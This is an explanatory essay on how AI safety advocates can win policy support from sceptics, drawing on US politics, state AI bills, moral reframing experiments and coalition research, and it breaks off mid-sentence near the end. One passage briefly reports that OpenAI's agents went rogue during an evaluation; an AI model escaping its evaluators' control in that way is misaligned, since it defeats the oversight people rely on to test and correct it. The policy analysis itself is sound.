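# Building AI safety policy with sceptics: strategies, alliances and evidence on outcomes

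## Who the sceptics are and what their support is needed for

AI safety policy consists of laws, standards and agreements meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Its advocates worry most about catastrophic risk, meaning mass harm caused by people misusing AI (to design a biological weapon, for example) or losing control of it. Most of the rules they propose would apply to the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those developers would have to accept outside testing, report incidents, or hold back a model that a court or agency judged too dangerous.

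Advocates cannot bring in such rules alone. A federal law in the United States needs a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Democrats, who are keener on such rules than Republicans, won both chambers in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at only 56 Senate seats. Donald Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. Rules also depend on companies letting inspectors in, and on foreign governments, because developers can work from more than one country.

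Many of the people who hold those votes and signatures are sceptics, meaning people with influence over policy who doubt the risk from AI, doubt that regulation is the remedy, or distrust those proposing it. So the practical question is whether advocates can make rules with people who do not share their beliefs. That requires broadening, which means adding supporters whose ideology or interests differ from those of existing advocates.

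### Three kinds of doubt

Sceptics have different reasons for doubt, and answering one may not address the others. Some doubt the risk itself. In September 2026 Trump called AI's supposed dangers to humanity a "hoax", according to an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times carried. Others object to regulation. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that month that America would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into regulating, and that the AI laboratories should "self-police".

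Johnson objects to regulation, and someone can share that objection while taking the danger very seriously, as Rishi Sunak did when he was British prime minister. *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reports that in a speech on 26 October 2023 he raised the prospect of humanity losing control of a superintelligence, and of extinction. According to the New Statesman, his policy message in that speech was that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

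People on both the right and the left distrust AI safety advocates. David Sacks, an investor who advised Trump on AI, has repeatedly attacked safety advocates and effective altruists (members of a philanthropic movement from which much of AI safety advocacy grew). On the left, Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". Both complaints are about the advocates rather than the evidence, so more evidence of danger will do little to change either man's mind.

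A sceptic's statements about the risk are also a poor guide to what he will sign. In the month of his "hoax" remark, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of the largest companies, as described in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord provides for internal and external safety auditors, but it is a voluntary public commitment that no statute obliges the companies to keep.

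### Where the main groups stand

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials on the American right who favour fast AI development with little regulation. They doubt regulation and loudly distrust the safety advocates who call for it. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI politics, offered an explanation in October 2025. The tech right brings money and expertise to the Republican coalition but few voters, so it avoids fights with Republicans who bring more. Attacking people worried about jobs or children would start such a fight, he argued, but attacking safety advocates would not, because no Republican senator belongs to their camp. Leicht is guessing at motives, and he also mentions old Silicon Valley feuds and the safety movement's own mistakes.

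The populist right (nationalist and religious conservatives who distrust large technology companies) needs little convincing that AI companies should be monitored. Senator Josh Hawley's bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the toughest before Congress in September 2026, would force developers to submit models to the government for testing. Leicht thinks this commitment to frontier safety is incidental, and expects that populists in power would instead slow the use of AI to protect jobs. This is only a forecast, while the bill already exists, but an ally's reasons do matter when the text of a bill is negotiated.

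Security hawks judge AI policy mainly by its effect on military and intelligence advantage, especially over China. Many of them see domestic safety rules as a handicap America imposes on itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how companies took up this argument, with OpenAI and Google both invoking global competition or national security when the government asked for advice on its AI plans. Once officials equate leadership in AI with national survival, an ordinary choice between stricter and looser rules becomes very hard to discuss. But the same priorities can lead hawks to support controls when a model itself threatens American networks.

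AI companies mostly concede the risk but have doubts about particular laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going really badly at one in four. By September 2026 no laboratory had fully backed any of the big state or federal proposals, apart from Anthropic's support for California's law. Meanwhile, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was backing Leading the Future, a political fund that helped to weaken state bills.

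The labour and environmental left is sceptical about catastrophe but wants regulation, often more of it than safety advocates do. *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) described a feud between "doomers", who fear future catastrophe, and "ethicists", who point to surveillance and bad working conditions now. Some ethicists regard talk of extinction as a trick by companies to distract from present harms. In spring 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt data-centre construction. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. Shakeel Hashim, writing about the bill in Transformer (*AI populism's safety problem*), called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition.

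Governments are reluctant for different reasons. Some fear falling behind, some resent rules written elsewhere, and some, like Sunak's, accept the danger but do not want legislation yet. American political alignments on AI also do not carry over well to other countries. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work, found that the radical left leaned towards restriction, while the radical right was more comfortable promoting adoption, citing national competition. The study covers work, not catastrophic risk, but advocates in Europe should not assume they will find a right-wing ally like Hawley.

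### Persuading, allying and bargaining

Persuading a sceptic means changing what they believe. Sunak is the standard example. He took up the risk as a cause after meeting prominent experts and company heads in 2023. Someone who has been persuaded may also help with later questions. But the gain depends on one person, who can leave office, and even after he was persuaded, Sunak stopped short of regulation.

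Allies can keep their own beliefs and back the same demand for different reasons, as they did in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a spending bill. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* (April 2026) describes opponents of such bans ranging from artists in Nashville to people who fear extinction, and he notes that a shared dislike was enough to unite them. They did not have to agree on what the states should enact. It is harder to build an alliance in favour of something, as Arnold and Toner wanted to do. They picked measures that doomers and ethicists could each support for their own reasons, including independent audits, a public register of AI incidents and clear legal liability.

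Safety advocates who bargain with sceptics have to give something up. In autumn 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed, and Leicht endorsed, a deal between safety advocates and the tech right based on federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The tech right would get relief from a patchwork of state rules, and the advocates would get federal rules on frontier safety. Brad Carson, whose group Public First Action campaigns for regulation with Anthropic's backing, has named two other possible concessions. Advocates could accept limits on how easily the government can shut down a model, and they could settle whether a bill covers only existential risks or also matters such as children's use of chatbots. Advocates have to decide which part of their programme they can do without, and they will not all agree.

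### What counts as a result

Sceptics' support is worth seeking only if it changes policy, and policy can change in several ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains an American example of each.

| Policy outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Attention on the agenda | Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025 |
| A proposal blocked | The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July 2025 |
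| A rule adopted | California enacted a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to disclose safety protocols and report incidents |
| The strength of the rule | Texas passed an AI act in 2025 after removing most of the duties on private companies |
| Enforcement | Colorado, having passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, postponed key compliance dates to mid-2026 |

Of these, attention is the easiest to win and to mistake for the others. The number of congressional witnesses on AI rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Congress has since passed a law against intimate deepfakes but no comprehensive AI law. Attention also brings in opponents. Between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13% to 37%, while academia's fell from 26% to 15%.

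September 2026 was a harder test, because salience (how much attention an issue gets from the public, lobbyists or legislators) had never been higher. In the middle of the month, Roll Call ran the headline *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even manage to introduce a joint bill before the election. By early December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, some of them bipartisan, but according to AP, lawmakers still had no consensus on the core of a law or on preemption.

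In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that a prominent issue gets attached to whatever voters are already angry about, such as prices, jobs or billionaires. That anger can stop a bill but is much less useful for drafting one, because a frontier safety law has to be precise and the angry parties want different things. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* provides some experimental evidence of a related problem. The study tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less likely to engage in political action. Fear of catastrophe may work differently from fear for one's job, but a poll that shows agreement does not show that anyone will press a legislator about it.

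### The expert-led approach of 2023 and its decline

The advocates' early successes came from persuading people at the top of government. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. On 24 May Sunak met Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats" and mentions a new taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that in June Sunak announced an international safety summit. His government also shifted the taskforce towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had called for slowing the AI race.

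*AI Safety* (2024) describes the end of 2023 as looking almost like coordinated action: 28 countries attended the summit, a White House order required developers to share safety results with the government, and Britain and the United States each gained a safety institute. This was a lot for a small network of experts to have helped bring about. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither Britain nor the United States passed a statute on frontier models.

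Research suggests why 2023 was a favourable year for experts to influence policy. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) sets out five conditions from the political scientist Mai'a Cross under which a network of experts tends to sway policy: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts can reach decision-makers; the policy field is coherent; the process is at an early or technocratic stage; and the experts are credible and more united than their rivals. At least one of these conditions, the early stage of the process, could only be temporary.

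Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, argued that the politics of AI safety had changed since 2023. Politicians then knew they were ignorant about AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it, and the explanations came with a warning. Two years later they had views of their own and overestimated how much they knew. The experts' reputations had changed too. Aides could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, California's bitterly contested 2024 bill on frontier models, and many Republicans associated the whole subject of AI safety with Biden-era regulation.

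As the briefings lost force, Leicht looked for another source of leverage and found none. Voters told pollsters that they favoured safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Safety was associated closely enough with Democrats to suffer when they lost, though no prominent Democrat had campaigned on it. A quiet bipartisan deal was also unlikely, because such deals suit cheap policies, and safety rules looked expensive and likely to set the US back in its race with China. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argued that September that trying to solve this by building a mass following would probably do more harm than good, partly because it would tie serious organisations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks.

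This describes early 2025 well, although the witness figures only partly fit. Academics made up a smaller share of witnesses at hearings, but the category that includes non-profit groups grew from 26% to 38%. The description is out of date for late 2026. The Democratic leaders in both chambers have called for urgent action, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, it cannot show how many people voted on catastrophic risk and how many on their electricity bill.

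### Allies, incidents and better models at once

It is hard to tell how much of the change since 2025 is due to broader alliances, because new allies, alarming incidents and more capable models all arrived together. On 15 September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and called for laws to slow AI down. The same day Vice-President J.D. Vance said that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop. Other events could also explain his remark. Less than a week before the assembly Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned in public and said on prime-time television that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OpenAI's agents had already gone rogue during an evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away.

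Cases where one cause appeared without the others are therefore more informative than their number suggests. One is the US government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in 2026. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, the host Jordan Schneider recalls that an administration publicly committed to doing nothing about AI suddenly intervened drastically. His guest, Leicht, traces the involvement of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to frightened banks that contacted the Treasury. Their account includes no coalition of advocates and sceptics. The Senate vote of July 2025 is the opposite case, since it involved a very broad alliance and came before Mythos.

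## How AI policy becomes partisan, and whether a different argument prevents it

American legislators were not initially split by party over AI. Between 2019 and 2022, the states considered about 150 bills on AI and algorithms, and some passed with votes from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines what kept the parties together in those years and what was starting to divide them. If partisan division comes from how advocates argue, they can change their arguments, but they face a harder choice if it comes from the policies they ask for.

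In December 2021 the three political scientists emailed 7,355 state legislators and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also followed four pieces of legislation through hearings and votes: a 2019 Idaho law on algorithms in bail decisions, Illinois's 2019 and 2021 rules on AI in hiring, a 2021 Colorado law on insurance pricing, and a 2022 Colorado law on facial recognition. None of these concerned frontier models, but they show how politicians handled AI before their parties had settled on a position.

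| What state legislators answered | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
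| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

Members of both parties worried about AI, and 65% of the whole sample wanted to start regulating it immediately. The parties disagreed about how much of the regulating government should do. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less willing than Democrats to pay for more government expertise in AI.

The survey's evidence of agreement is weaker than its evidence of disagreement. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, a gap of less than about 18 points between the parties could easily be chance, so the survey would have missed a moderate difference in concern. People who answer an email about AI policy also probably care more about it than their colleagues do.

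Still, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a separate survey comparing answers from 2022 and 2023, also reports that Democrats and Republicans were closer on what AI would do than on which policies they wanted. It gives some reason for optimism, since by 2023 a majority of the Republican officials supported government regulation of AI. Jacobson and colleagues are more pessimistic about the years since, and cite the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as one sign that AI has become politically contested.

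### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers", features of a bill that can set off conflict between parties: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and the bill's policy area.

Sponsors who defined the problem as one of privacy, or of software that nobody could inspect, tended to win votes from both parties. When sponsors talked about racial bias, legislators returned to an argument they had been having for decades. Illinois passed its hiring law with bipartisan support in 2019, when the debate was about transparency and privacy. Two years later, an amendment brought the debate back to bias, and some Republicans withdrew their support.

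That amendment also changed what the law required employers to do. The 2019 law required them to tell applicants that AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. The amendment required firms that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. It had no enforcement provisions, but some legislators still thought it too heavy a burden on small businesses.

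Who takes part in a debate matters because the parties listen to different people. When asked whose advice counts on AI, Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. The two parties were about equally willing to hear from academics on specific questions, such as ethics or national security. In the Colorado insurance debate, ten insurance associations opposed twelve civil-rights, consumer and economic-justice groups, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported the facial-recognition bill, only two witnesses opposed it, and Republicans were divided.

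A policy area, which political scientists call a "subsystem", is an established field such as criminal justice or insurance, with its own lobbyists, experts and long-running disputes. A bill that enters the field becomes part of those disputes. But AI is relevant to so many fields that a sponsor often has some choice about which one to place a bill in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It differs from the better-known practice of venue shopping, in which advocates look for the friendliest court, agency or legislature. Colorado's facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which made it harder to treat as another fight about policing.

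### How Idaho's bail bill won unanimous support

Idaho's House Bill 118 shows the triggers acting together. The bill covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, originally wanted public access to the documents behind any such tool and proof that it was free of bias.

At the committee hearing, supporters of the bill warned that the software could let racial bias into bail decisions. One representative denied that the tools were racially biased. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys objected that the existing system already discriminated against people without money, and that the bill would address a theoretical problem by delaying a reform that might help them.

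Chaney changed his argument. He now said his main worry was that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to any factor. The bill narrowly passed committee, and legislators then removed the requirement to prove the software was unbiased. They kept the requirement to open the records, with no exemption for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

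Several things besides Chaney's new argument may have helped the bill succeed. The new version required less. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which broadened the dispute from criminal justice to government software in general. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, was central to the drafting. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a strong reason to want scrutiny of the competing software. Nobody can tell from this one bill whether the new argument would have worked without the smaller demand or the bail insurers.

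Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that had become law. They found five cases of AI regulation enacted from 2019 to 2022 and left out one, from Alabama, because they could not get enough of the legislative record. They can examine how conflict shaped successful bills but, as they acknowledge, not the bills that failed because of it. If sponsors in ten other states had also talked about transparency and lost, the study would not include them. Advocates therefore cannot use it to estimate how much a transparency argument raises the odds of passage, or whether it raises them at all.

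Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat could vote for a notice requirement as a first step towards stronger rules, while a Republican could vote for it to prevent them. One Illinois Democrat, Representative Flowers, argued that notice alone might give employers cover to use AI without addressing discrimination. Advocates of frontier safety could likewise win broad support for a disclosure rule, then find that many of their allies consider the matter closed.

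### How moral reframing is supposed to work

Reframing means arguing for the same policy in terms of values the audience already holds. The best-developed version, moral reframing, draws on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account in which people judge right and wrong by a handful of intuitions: care and fairness, which concern the treatment of individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity, which concern the cohesion of a group. In American surveys, liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five.

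People usually argue from their own values, so a liberal who wants universal healthcare will tend to talk about unfairness. To reframe the argument for a conservative, the liberal could say that universal healthcare protects the country from infectious disease and keeps it strong against its enemies. A conservative who dislikes universal healthcare then hears it defended with a value he holds. The theory predicts that he will find it easier to adjust his view of healthcare than to give up the value.

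Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested this with American online workers. Participants rated their agreement with positions on nine issues, including healthcare, pornography and military spending, on a scale from −100 to 100, and rated them again about a week later. Before the second rating, one group read short arguments based on care and fairness, another read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and a control group read none. After attention checks, 375 people remained.

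| Average change in agreement, in points | No argument | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |

Compared with the control group, conservatives moved by 8 or 9 points on a 200-point scale, whichever kind of argument they read (standardised effects of 0.44 and 0.54, conventionally about medium). Liberals responded only to arguments about care and fairness. So matching the argument to the audience mattered for liberals, but care and fairness arguments worked on conservatives at least as well as conservative ones did, which weakens the case for a special pitch to the right. Jansson and Strimling measured opinions straight after people had read the arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasted.

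*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* reported earlier, mixed results from two experiments about the 2016 presidential candidates, the first of which supported the theory more clearly than the second. The theory predicts an interaction, meaning that the argument that works better on liberals should differ from the one that works better on conservatives. In the second experiment, this interaction was not statistically significant on two of three measures and was marginal on the third.

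Climate research has since provided a much larger test. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. The team included Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who did much of the early work on moral reframing. Six messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. According to ScienceUpFirst's summary, an appeal to protect the purity of American land was among the stronger ones. But persuasiveness varied little between parties, which weakens the case that each side needs its own message. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

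Guessing the audience's values wrongly can also do harm. In three other climate experiments, with 3,455 participants in total, care and compassion was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Messages based on each person's actual top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

A shift of a few points in public attitudes might decide a referendum, but safety advocates usually need something like the vote of a particular senator, who has donors and a party leader to consider and whose staff check where an argument came from. None of these experiments measured whether an argument could win that kind of support.

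Moral reframing also assumes that people disagree because their values differ, which is often not true of disagreements about extinction. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a set of language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

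Podcast guests may not reason like legislators, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that motivate them. But Mike Johnson's objection, that regulation would make America lose the race with China, is also largely a prediction. A patriotic case for safety rules gives him a reason to want them to work, but it doesn't show that they won't slow American companies down.

### What the AI experiments measured

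Fewer experiments have tested messages about AI, and most vary the harm described rather than the moral value appealed to. The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants read five headlines about catastrophic risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

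In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI's existential risks did not consistently reduce concern about its present harms, which weakens the complaint from the left that talk of extinction is a distraction. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones regardless of which headlines they read. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but reported effects only for all participants together, so their article does not show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently.

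In a randomised trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab tested how reading about different harms from AI affected 3,467 British adults' willingness to act. Environmental damage motivated participants most. On an index where it scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of willingness to act than a survey answer, though signing takes very little effort. The trial also covered only British adults, so it doesn't show what would move American conservatives.

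Attending a long event may change people's views more than reading a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and debate at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

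There was no control group, and 93% of the audience already agreed before the event that the risk should be a global priority, so this is little evidence about sceptics. But the contrast between newcomers and experts fits the story of Rishi Sunak in 2023, and it suggests why a briefing would have less effect on a senator who has spent three years hearing about AI.

None of these experiments compared a national-security argument for frontier rules with one about children. Experiments on AI that vary the messenger's party are even harder to find, though advocates often say that conservatives need to hear this from conservatives. That advice may well be right, but for now it rests on experience and on research about other subjects. The figures by party come from surveys of existing opinion, and neither the surveys nor the experiments recorded how legislators voted.

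### Two attempts to persuade American conservatives

*Making a conservative case for alignment* (2024) describes how AE Studio, a company that does alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), spent months in 2024 talking to Republicans in case Trump won the election. More than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists the company had surveyed did not identify as conservative, so it thought conservatives were a neglected audience.

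Its staff met representatives from the House AI task force, senior congressional aides and think-tank researchers. They started with technical basics, such as how little developers understand about what happens inside their models, then moved on to weak security at the big laboratories and Chinese theft of intellectual property. They held back specific requests until the listener had taken in how powerful AI might become. By their account, people then began to suggest measures themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute and preparations at the Pentagon.

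AE Studio had changed its request as well as its vocabulary. It asked Republicans for a publicly and privately funded research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, rather than for a slowdown in AI development or restrictions on open-source models. The pitch relied on the hope of finding techniques that make AI systems both safer and more capable, and the company thought the incoming government would refuse any safety measure that significantly reduced capability. Such a request is easy to accept, but it does not address the situations in which safety requires giving something up, which are the ones where advocates want binding rules.

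AE Studio acknowledges in its account that it is fairly new to policy and that it does the kind of neglected research it was recommending. The account describes how people reacted in meetings but doesn't identify any bills introduced or votes changed.

Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, took nearly the opposite approach. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025) is the text of his speech to a Washington gathering that drew about 1,200 people, many of them Trump administration staff. He argued that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would ruin five things his audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He covered extinction fairly quickly, because he had noticed that many listeners found it speculative, and spent most of his time on what would happen if humanity survived.

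The rest was almost pure reframing. Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would take people's jobs and never assimilate. He said that husbands would stop being breadwinners, that chatbots would replace spouses, and that Silicon Valley was building itself a false god. His demands were as strict as any in the safety movement: a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced by regulation and treaties, and a campaign to stigmatise anyone who worked on it.

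Miller thought the talk had gone well. He got good questions, several approaches from conservative media and an interview with Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, all of which count as attention in the terms used for policy outcomes.

Religious language may not have earned it. Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, reanalysed 43 studies and estimated that a religious message moves political attitudes by about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1 point, so the true average could be zero. Endorsements by religious leaders had the same average effect, and religious people did not respond more strongly than others. Effects varied widely between studies, from −14 to +31 points for religious messages, so a particular speech could still change attitudes.

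Kaj Sotala, who was on Miller's own side, objected in a comment on the published text of the speech. He had expected to like an attempt to find common ground with conservatives, but he thought the speech demonised people who build AI and much of the safety community. Miller had included "Rationalists", members of an intellectual movement that did a great deal to start the field of AI safety, among those worshipping a new technological god. Sotala expected the speech to lead sympathetic listeners to discount many of the people who had worked hardest on technical safety and governance.

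Miller replied that this was more or less the idea. He wrote that moral stigma was the main tool available, and that technical safety work often served to make companies look responsible while they pressed ahead. His reply makes sense if the aim is to make building superintelligence shameful, because that takes anger more than engineering. It makes much less sense for a frontier safety law, because somebody has to design the tests and read the results, and the people best able to do that are often the ones he told his audience to distrust.

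### Whether the demands have to change too

In February 2025 Leicht warned AI safety advocates against "reframing without reconsidering". Many of them had concluded that they should use language that appeals to Republicans, perhaps by relabelling AI safety as AI security. Leicht thought this underestimated politicians, who would notice if advocates of "AI security" asked Congress for the same limits on open models that advocates of "AI safety" had requested a year earlier. In his view, a new name can signal a change of agenda, but the agenda has to change first. Adding export controls and secure data centres had not been enough, because advocates had dropped none of their earlier proposals.

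Much of the evidence supports his view. The surveys of state and local officials both found a wider gap over remedies than over dangers, so convincing a Republican that AI is risky is probably easier than winning agreement on what to do about it. Idaho's bill won unanimous support after its sponsor dropped a requirement. AE Studio got its warm reception for a request that required Republicans to give up very little. In the climate experiments, new wording changed attitudes slightly but had no effect on donations.

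The Idaho and AE Studio cases don't prove that new wording fails by itself, because the wording and the demand changed together in both. Colorado is a partial counterexample, because some Republicans there evidently didn't need a weaker rule to vote for regulation. The state's insurance law had companies test and report on their own systems, without enforcement, and no Republicans supported it. The facial-recognition law was tougher, since it stopped police and public schools from acquiring the technology for a time, yet some of the Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for this one. It probably helped that the second law restrained the government rather than private business.

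Leicht's claim is harder to apply to Josh Hawley. His testing bill with Richard Blumenthal is close to what safety advocates originally wanted. Hawley already distrusted the companies, so nobody had to weaken the demand for him. This suggests a narrower version of Leicht's claim, that the demand has to fit the particular sceptic and that rewording it won't make it fit someone who objects to regulation itself.

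A proper test would vary the argument and the demand separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a design that could do part of this. Respondents compare pairs of proposals that differ in their stated purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), who regulates (governments or the firms themselves), and whether the rules are national or international. This lets researchers estimate how much the purpose matters when the rule stays the same. However, the respondents are members of the public, while legislators know who sent them a proposal and what that sender has asked for before.

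Reframing also has drawbacks that a one-off experiment won't detect. For example, advocates may be reluctant to use it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use the technique, and traced the opposition to concerns about integrity.

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), Leicht argued that groups which suddenly started calling their projects "America First" gave up their one advantage, a reputation for neutral expertise, and still weren't accepted as Republicans. They also joined in talk of an AI race, which the administration then used to justify freer exports of advanced chips, a policy most of the groups opposed. He made an exception for groups whose work did fit Republican priorities, such as competition with China, and thought they should say so.

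Leicht also warned that Democrats might come to see frontier safety as a Republican cause and reject it, even if Republicans had never adopted it. He expected the advocates to need Democrats again soon, quite possibly after the midterms.

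## Whether mixed lobbying coalitions win more often

If new wording won't persuade a senator who objects to regulation itself, advocates can still change who asks. A senator who ignores an AI safety group may listen when an insurers' association, a police union and a church make the same request. Political scientists have studied whether such mixed coalitions win more often, mostly on issues unrelated to AI. They find that variety sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, depending in large part on how the allies differ from each other.

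### What an unlikely alliance tells a lawmaker

Legislators face far more bills than they can examine, and they often can't tell which ones will lose them votes. Lobbyists could tell them but have reasons to exaggerate. If three drug companies support a health bill, a legislator learns only that it is good for drug companies. If a drug company, a doctors' association and a patients' group support it, she learns that people who often disagree have settled their differences, which leaves fewer of them to attack her for voting yes. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) calls this a signal of broad support. It is believable partly because groups with little in common wouldn't make the effort to form an alliance for a bill they only mildly liked.

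*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff rely on a coalition's credibility instead of examining its claims. If so, a safety group with weak credentials among Republicans could gain more from a well-regarded partner than from a better briefing paper.

Mixed coalitions can also combine their members' resources. Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines how advocates for poor Americans lobbied in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform. These groups had few resources and made up for it by working with partners who had different ones. A coalition can therefore win even if legislators infer nothing from its breadth, for example because one member has good lawyers and another has branches in every state.

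However, *The Logic of Brokerage* (Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of joining an alliance, including the time and effort of organising it, the need to compromise, the difficulty of claiming credit afterwards, and the damage to a group's reputation among its own members. The demand also tends to get vaguer, because the coalition can only ask for what everyone in it will accept.

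Groups accept some of these drawbacks surprisingly often. Hanegraaff and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries and found that over 40% spent time building relationships with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. Citizen groups did so less than others. The researchers think groups gain a lasting place among the insiders whom policymakers consult, rather than victory on any one issue. Such networking is looser than a coalition, which needs a shared goal, but opponents often find out through it whether they have one.

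### Junk's 122 coalitions

Junk tested the theory on 122 active coalitions, whose members worked together rather than merely sharing an opinion. They lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A coalition counted as more diverse if its members represented a wider range of social and economic interests, and as more successful if it got more of the policy it wanted. An issue counted as salient if many advocates were competing over it, whether or not the public had noticed.

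Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on salient issues, but less successful on obscure ones. Junk gives two reasons why salience might make the difference. Policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so they value signs of broad support more. Outside pressure also gives members of a diverse coalition a stronger incentive to overcome their differences. On obscure issues, those differences are just as hard to overcome, but members have less incentive to try and policymakers have less reason to fear a backlash.

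Statisticians call a pattern like this an interaction, and a simple equation captures it:

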